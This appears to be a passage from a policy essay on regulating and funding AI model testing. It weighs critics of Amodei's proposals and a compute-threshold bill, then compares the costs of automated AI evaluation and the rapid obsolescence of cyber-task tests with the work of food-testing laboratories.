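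Amodei's proposals have critics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection also has some force for testing, since a rule that suits the leader's existing practices could burden its rivals. But it concerns who should write the rules, so it would not apply to a levy that Congress designed.

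David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised a separate bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He thought some of its ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually cover many start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. An allowance like the one in EY's plan would spare the smallest companies from a levy.

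Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy researcher, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

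### Automation and ageing tests

Councils still take thousands of chemical food samples a year, whereas AI testers have few products to examine but much to learn about each. In the terms used for food laboratories, AI testers are more likely to lack capability than capacity.

Automation may therefore help less than it seems. Suppose an institute spends £8 million a year on staff who design tests and £2 million on running them, enough to test ten models at £200,000 each. If automation cut the cost of running the tests by 90 per cent, the institute could test 100 models for the same £2 million, which is probably more than it needs. If it still tested only ten, it would save £1.8 million, or 18 per cent of its total budget. It would save much more if AI could also design the tests. Cotra mentions that METR did not publish the prompts from its Hugging Face investigation, which suggests that its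 staff already use AI models to analyse evidence.

Running the tests costs money in the meantime. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for computing alone. Shared software such as Inspect can reduce the cost of setting up a test because institutes can use each other's work, though food laboratories cannot share their methods as cheaply.

AI tests also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to DIGIT. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. If the doubling continued, tasks would have to become longer by a factor of

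2^(t / 8)

after t months to remain equally difficult. Over a three-year grant that comes to about 23, so testers who began with one-hour tasks would need tasks of about 23 hours by the end. The estimate dates from 2025, and Cotra wrote in September 2026 that progress seemed to have accelerated.

A food laboratory can use the same DNA test for horse meat for years because the DNA it detects does not change, but an AI institute has to replace its tests as models improve. If it received enough money to build its tests but not to replace them, it could keep all its staff and equipment and still, within a few years, be unable to tell advanced models apart.
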